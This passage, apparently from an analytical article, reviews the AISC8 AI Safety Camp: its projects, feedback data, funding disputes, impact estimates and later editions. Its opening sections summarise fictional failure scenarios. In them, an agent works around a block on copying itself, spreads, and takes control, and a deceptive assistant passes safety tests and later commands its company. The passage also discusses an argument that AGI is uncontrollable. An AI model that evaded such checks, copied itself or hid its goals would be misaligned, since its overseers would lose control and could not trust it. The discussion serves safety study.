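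The team turned two of the routes into stories. In *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), open-source developers build an agent that rewrites its own code to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics problems. They add a routine to stop it from running copies of itself. The agent treats the error message as a bug and finds a way around it with another language model's help. Copies spread to other servers, and detection programs remove the easiest to find, leaving those that hide best. The copies fight over computing power, which brings down online services and supply chains. One agent then gains control by persuading people that it can end the crisis.

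*A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (2023) is set in 2026, when a company called MegaAI trains a personal assistant that passes every safety test. The company's safety team warns that an AI with a hidden goal would also pass, since it would know that bad behaviour could get it retrained or shut down. Managers say they will launch the assistant unless the team can prove within four weeks that it is deceiving them. The team finds nothing conclusive, so the company launches it. A year later, the directors are taking orders from it.

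A scenario like this can show that a chain of events makes sense and identify the decisions it depends on. In *A Friendly Face*, the managers demand proof of danger instead of proof of safety. The available tools can't provide either, so the rule makes a launch almost certain. A real company could avoid that mistake even if the rest of the story is unlikely.

A scenario can't establish how likely its events are. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the previous ones, the whole sequence has about a one in three chance. Every added detail makes the story easier to picture but less probable. But many different sequences could lead to the same result, so you can't infer much about the overall risk from the low probability of any one story.

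The team presented the stories as illustrations and listed several doubtful assumptions behind *Agentic Mess*. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued that the big laboratories would always have the most capable systems and that the open-source models of the time were too weak to start such a process. Von Wendt agreed that the scenario was not the most likely. The team had chosen it because few people had described it in detail and because it wanted to show that open-source work could be dangerous too.

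### Can anyone keep AGI safe?

Remmelt Ellen's project made a much stronger claim, that no method could keep AGI safe in the long run. In *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023), Ellen credits the technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a philosopher and Ellen's mentor. The argument has four main premises:

1. AGI, as Ellen defines it, is machinery that learns and that makes and replaces its own parts without human help. The parts and the code running on them change over time.
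2. Some of these changes affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed parts survive or multiply. Such changes become more common even if nobody planned them.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. Melting silicon for chips takes more than 1,400 °C, for example, while human bodies need something close to room temperature.
4. To stay safe, the system has to detect the effects of its parts, predict where they will lead, compare them with its goals and correct the harmful ones. It can do this for only a small share of the effects, which is too few to counteract the selection described in the second premise.

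Ellen concludes that AGI would eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans, whatever goals it started with. This could take decades or centuries, and Landry estimates less than 500 years. Ellen calls the process substrate-needs convergence. The more familiar worry is that an AI would seek power to achieve its goals. Substrate-needs convergence instead works like natural selection and doesn't depend on the machinery having harmful goals.

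The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a reader called Mitchell accepted that the pressure was real but argued that it could be resisted. Humans resist tempting incentives for generations, Mitchell said, citing Hindus in India, who have long refused to eat cows. A superintelligent system might do far better, with many separate safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Mitchell concluded that failure is not logically necessary, since some minds in some worlds would succeed even if others failed.

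Ellen replied that there is a "fundamental inequality" between evolution and control. Selection can act on every physical effect the machinery has, while control is limited to effects the system can sense, process and correct. Greater intelligence doesn't close the gap, because it requires more components, which have more effects to track. Ellen accepted that redundant safeguards work in aircraft, where engineers know what they need to protect. But a system that keeps learning and rebuilding itself would change in ways that the designers of its original safeguards couldn't anticipate.

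The reply makes a good case that control will always be incomplete, but incomplete control can be enough. A thermostat doesn't track individual air molecules, yet it keeps a room at a steady temperature because it only has to correct the overall result. Ellen anticipated part of this objection, writing that a system might manage temperature and pressure but that countless other conditions would matter too. Those conditions make the task bigger but don't prove it impossible. Ellen also asked critics to show first that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model, but the burden of proof is on Ellen, who claims that safety is impossible.

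The gap is easier to see in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a later restatement that Ellen helped edit. It asserts that an AI would always need more control to preserve its goals than any system can have, but leaves the proof to other work. Commenters on both sides agreed that the dispute depends on this claim. One critic pointed out that small errors don't have to build up, because a system can operate well within its limits and spend resources on backups. A defender replied with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes. The example shows that careful organisations can miss something important, which is a reason for caution, but not that every control system must eventually fail.

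Mitchell thought the argument would be more persuasive as a case that building such machines is unwise. Ellen responded that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. Practical impossibility would be easier to defend than logical impossibility, though it still needs evidence about how well control could work. Critics later cited the argument when they questioned Ellen's judgement as an organiser.

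The team's other members pursued their own questions. Shafira Noh, for instance, connected AI safety with the Islamic gift economy, in which a product is good only if the whole system that produces it is good.

### Research agendas and AI in science

Robert Kralisch's team assessed two broad approaches to alignment research. It found inherently interpretable architectures (AI designs that people can understand from the start) promising but slow to develop. It was more wary of "positive attractors", an approach that tries to draw AI systems towards good behaviour. The team warned that it could encourage less safe research and attract people who lacked the necessary caution, and did not recommend it as a major framework.

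Eleni Angelou's team studied how well AI could do science, since systems that are good at research could be dangerous but might also help with alignment. In 2023 the team found that models could suggest hypotheses and design experiments but could not do research on their own. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers removed some obvious mistakes, though the team couldn't tell whether this made the model more truthful or just more convincing. The finding about independent research was out of date by October 2026, at least in mathematics. By then an unreleased OpenAI model had produced solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

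## Was the camp worth running, and for whom?

AISC8 received the lowest average rating of the five online camps from 2020 to 2024. In 34 feedback forms, participants rated how likely they were to recommend the camp to a friend, and the average was 7.56 out of 10. The table uses figures from AI Safety Camp and leaves out AISC7, which had no feedback form.

| Question | AISC6 (2022) | AISC8 (2023) | AISC9 (2024) |
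|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to recommend the camp (out of 10) | 8.68 | 7.56 | 8.30 |
| Satisfied with the camp (out of 5) | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.05 |
| Satisfied with own productivity (out of 5) | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.48 |
| Satisfied with communication and information (out of 5) | 3.95 | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Likely to ask a teammate for help (out of 5) | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Likely to ask someone from another team (out of 5) | 2.74 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
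| Forms returned | 19 | 34 | 44 |

Participants felt about as productive as in the other two editions, and they thought the organisers communicated better than in 2022. Poor administration therefore probably doesn't explain the lower overall score.

About half of the 65 team members answered, or 43% of the 79 people on the teams if the leads filled in the form too. People who had drifted away were probably the least likely to reply, so the true average may be lower. If the 45 people who didn't answer had all given the camp a 6, for example, the average would have been 6.7. But AISC6 and AISC9 had no better response rates, so missing answers don't easily explain why AISC8 scored below them. The difference might be due to chance. If individual scores typically varied by two points, a gap as large as the one between AISC6 and AISC8 would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

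The drop in score is more likely to have come from first-year problems with the format, or from a few unhappy teams lowering the average, than from the change from mentors to research leads itself. AISC9 kept the research leads, and most of the score came back. The organisers published no breakdown by team, so it is hard to tell. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining because they would have learned more by spending the time on other things. This was almost certainly someone from AISC8, since AISC9 had begun less than two weeks earlier.

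### An evaluator's doubts

By January 2024 the organisers had no money for another edition. Their appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, started an argument about whether funders had been right to turn them down.

Oliver Habryka had evaluated the camp for the LTFF and recommended against funding it. He looked mainly at the research leads and their plans, and found only a small fraction of them promising. He considered funding only those teams but decided there were too few. He still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps, but the leads now seemed much weaker to him, so he considered the camp's past record a poor guide to its future.

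It isn't clear which edition the criticism was about. Habryka thought it was the 2023 virtual camp, which would be AISC8, and remembered a new emphasis on research leads, which fits that edition. But the LTFF approved $72,500 for AISC8 stipends. AI Safety Camp also says the evaluator expressed little interest in its "do not build uncontrollable AI" area, which first appeared in AISC9. The criticism may therefore apply to AISC9, though the two editions chose their leads in much the same way.

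Linsefors replied a year later, in the comments on Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, another funding appeal. Linsefors called Habryka's view one person's opinion and said that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do and disagree about which projects are good. Projects at the camp didn't compete for places, so a weak one didn't push out a strong one, and Linsefors thought many newcomers would learn more from a mediocre project than from studying alone.

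This is a reasonable defence of the camp as training, but it defends the research only if experts disagree about which projects are worthwhile. The organisers could have checked by asking several researchers to each rate all fourteen plans. If the ratings had varied widely, Habryka's low opinion would count for less. If everyone had picked the same three or four, a smaller camp might have done nearly as much good.

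### Thomas Kwa's criticisms

Thomas Kwa, who had published AI safety research, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing to fund AISC. Kwa argued that MATS was now more prestigious and that the strongest applicants could go there or straight to an AI company. Linsefors agreed that AISC participants were less talented on average, but said this was deliberate because the camp exists to reach people selective programmes miss. Linsefors argued that those programmes are enough only if top talent is all that matters and they never reject anyone worth accepting. Some AISC participants later got into MATS, which suggests that selective programmes do miss people, or that the camp helped those participants improve.

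A funder could still prefer MATS without believing either of those things, if it thought its next dollar would do more good there. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in AISC6, thought MATS had more impact per participant but that AISC was about fifty times cheaper. Linsefors guessed that MATS cost around $50,000 per person. AISC8 cost about $1,100 per person, including the organisers' pay, so by that guess one MATS place would cost as much as about 45 places at the camp.

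That comparison includes only the funder's money. The camp was very cheap for donors, but it also relied heavily on participants' time. Forty-five people working 150 hours each would put in 6,750 hours, more than three years of full-time work, and most of them would get little or no pay for it.

Kwa also complained that the camp published little. Only two papers on the organisers' list dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 participant who had given the camp €5,000, pointed out that the list had only eight papers, too few to show a decline. Linsefors said the list left out what alumni published after the camp, and that most of the benefit came from the skills they gained. Ellen added that the organisers had never pushed teams towards prestigious journals or conferences.

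Neither Kwa's list nor the one Ellen gave a year later included the three papers that AISC8's teams had published by the end of 2023. Two were on mazes, and one was on whether language models' explanations match their answers. Kwa's count was therefore unfair to AISC8, partly because the organisers had advertised its work poorly. Three papers from fourteen part-time teams is a respectable result for beginners, though the number of papers doesn't measure how important the research was.

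Kwa also compared the soft optimisation team's report with Kwa's own post on a related topic, which had taken nine person-weeks. Kwa thought the team's report was slightly worse and shorter, and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, from four people working half-time for twelve weeks, plus some of Gillen's time. A team member who had worked about ten hours a week put the total at 12 to 15. The lower figure is more plausible, because four people working ten hours a week for twelve to fifteen weeks comes to that total. Even by this count, the team was slower than Kwa, but its members had spent much of the time learning the subject.

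The third criticism was about Ellen, who had been sharing Forrest Landry's writing arguing that nobody can control AGI. Kwa was 90% sure the writing was crankery and worried that Ellen couldn't tell it from good research. Ellen replied that Kwa was relying on other people's reactions instead of examining the argument, and noted that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. Ellen admitted sharing some posts before they were clear enough. Bushnaq also considered the posts cranky, but said Ellen had posted similar material during AISC6 and the camp had still been excellent.

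The direct effect on AISC8 was small. Landry's argument took up one of fourteen projects, and Linsefors, who doubted its conclusion, was helping to run the camp. The effect on the camp's reputation is harder to judge. In early 2025 a critic reported hearing several people hesitate to join because of Ellen. Even if many others felt the same way, applications rose from 219 for AISC8 to 418 for AISC10. They might have included fewer strong candidates, but nobody has published data on that.

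Kwa later softened some of this, adding one note to the original comment to say that it was not an attack on Ellen's character and another to direct readers to Linsefors's point about skills. Kwa also allowed that Linsefors might be right about why lower average talent was acceptable. But Kwa did not change position on Landry's argument, and still thought that conferences and peer review were useful for new researchers.

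### How many researchers did the camp produce?

The best attempt to measure the camp's effect is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers commissioned. Its main estimate rests on three earlier editions, AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, which Arb Research chose because enough time had passed to see what people did afterwards. Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants.

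Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. The researchers removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. The researchers estimated that 5–10% of participants would become AI safety researchers because of the camp, and were 70% confident in that range. With only eight people, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

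The estimated cost of each new researcher is a year's budget divided by the expected number of new researchers. It is based on an assumed 100 participants a year and the $60,000 to $300,000 that the organisers proposed to spend in future, not on what earlier camps had cost.

| Annual budget | Share who become researchers | New researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 10% | 10 | $6,000 |
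| $60,000 | 5% | 5 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | 10 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | 5% | 5 | $60,000 |

The organisers quoted the two middle results, $12,000 to $30,000, in their appeal. But there is no reason to assume that a low budget goes with a low success rate or a high budget with a high one, so the full range of $6,000 to $60,000 better reflects the uncertainty. For comparison, Arb Research calculated that the LTFF's grants for people learning to do AI safety research averaged $53,000 for a year.

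The same method gives a rough estimate for AISC8. With organisers' pay at the bare minimum, the camp cost about $87,000. If 5–10% of its 65 team members became researchers because of it, that would be three to seven people, at roughly $13,000 to $27,000 each. But the 5–10% rate comes from other editions, and nearly half of the participants in those editions were in AISC6, where mentors supervised the teams. Sam Holton, the assessment's main researcher, wrote in a comment on it that repeating the analysis for AISC8 would be interesting because of the camp's size.

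The method's main weakness is that it can't show what people would have done without the camp. Everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety, and some would have found another way in. Arb Research also surveyed people from every edition, including AISC8. Of the 24 who answered, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started on alignment research, and another eight said it had given them a nudge but they were already heading that way. Only about a tenth of all past participants answered, and those with strong opinions were more likely to do so. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the rate among all past participants would be just 1.6%.

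Kwa also objected that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. A camp that produced one excellent researcher could be worth more than a camp that produced ten mediocre ones, but it would score only a tenth as high by this measure. Arb Research acknowledged that it had not assessed the quality of anyone's research.

The evaluation's independence was also in question. Holton had no connection with the camp, but co-author Misha Yagudin had taken part in early editions. Linsefors said the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation and were unlikely to pay for another. Others in the discussion doubted that people often criticise a client strongly, even one who pays only once. Ellen agreed that readers should be somewhat sceptical of the findings.

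### What AISC8's alumni gained

An earlier outside assessment, *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, lists several benefits that a count of new researchers would miss. For example, the camp can help people find out whether the work suits them, or bring together a group that continues afterwards. Both can matter even if a team's first project isn't very good.

AISC8's clearest success was its policy team, which stayed together and became the AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, a member of the team, wrote in January 2025 that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp. Gil also believed that the European standards would otherwise have been much weaker. The claim about the job is easier to accept, because many people worked on the standards and nobody can know what they would have written without the Lab.

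The grants that followed are better documented. Ellen lists $594,000 for the policy project, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had declined to replace the camp's own FTX funds. That is more than two-fifths of the $1.4 million Ellen counts for projects from all editions, and no other AISC8 project is on the list. Funders evidently found the work promising, but the benefits fell unevenly. One team received far more money than the whole camp had cost, while most teams left little except reports and what their members had learned.

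Ellen also credits the camp's alumni with 43 jobs in AI safety and ten new organisations. Those figures cover every edition and include jobs people might have got anyway, so they can't be used to judge AISC8.

Other AISC8 participants described more personal benefits. Karl von Wendt reported learning a lot about AI and how to communicate its risks, as a participant in 2022 and as a lead in 2023. Kanad Chakrabarti, from the Cyborgism team, called the camp accessible and a decent route to more intensive programmes, and came back for two more editions. These comments are good evidence that the camp helped some people, but not of how many it helped, because they appeared under a request for donations, where satisfied people are more likely to write.

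The camp probably suited people who had a job or a degree to finish, or who lived far from the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where many AI safety organisations are. It was riskier for those who couldn't yet judge a project. Linsefors thought that participants are adults who can read a plan and decide whether it is worth their time. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project, thought this expected too much of newcomers and wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly. Linsefors answered that every lead already had to explain how the project could reduce AI risk. That requirement helps, but a beginner may still not notice when a plausible explanation is wrong.

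### The editions that followed

After the salary freeze of June 2023, the operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the next edition, AISC9, as volunteers. It began in January 2024 with 122 team members, almost twice as many as AISC8. Linsefors put the total at 159, counting everyone, which made it the largest camp so far, and it had the smallest staff.

In the format AISC8 introduced, leads chose and managed their own teams. The best argument for it is that two organisers could therefore handle nearly twice as many people, and participants were happier than the year before. The organisers still had to give feedback on every project proposal, which Linsefors called the biggest bottleneck.

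Private donors rescued the tenth edition, in 2025, by giving $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund. That edition had 31 teams and 156 team members. Robert Kralisch, who had led an AISC8 project, joined Linsefors and Ellen as an organiser. Linsefors then stepped back, tired of organising but still convinced that the camp was worthwhile. AI Safety Camp reports that its projects led to published papers, grants for further research and moves into full-time AI safety work.

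AI Safety Camp kept the format for AISC11, which ran online from January to April 2026, though it now calls the leads "project leads". Nell Watson, another AISC8 lead, was one of AISC11's project leads. The camp has tightened its rules for campaigning projects, which some critics feared would make the field look careless. In a later call for leads, it asked those running such projects to have experience overseeing campaigning work or a solid plan to recruit people who do.

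In March 2026 Ellen announced a fundraiser for a twelfth edition. AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 for basic costs and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. It also intends to examine the assumptions behind each research proposal more rigorously before accepting it, which is close to what Leong had asked for.
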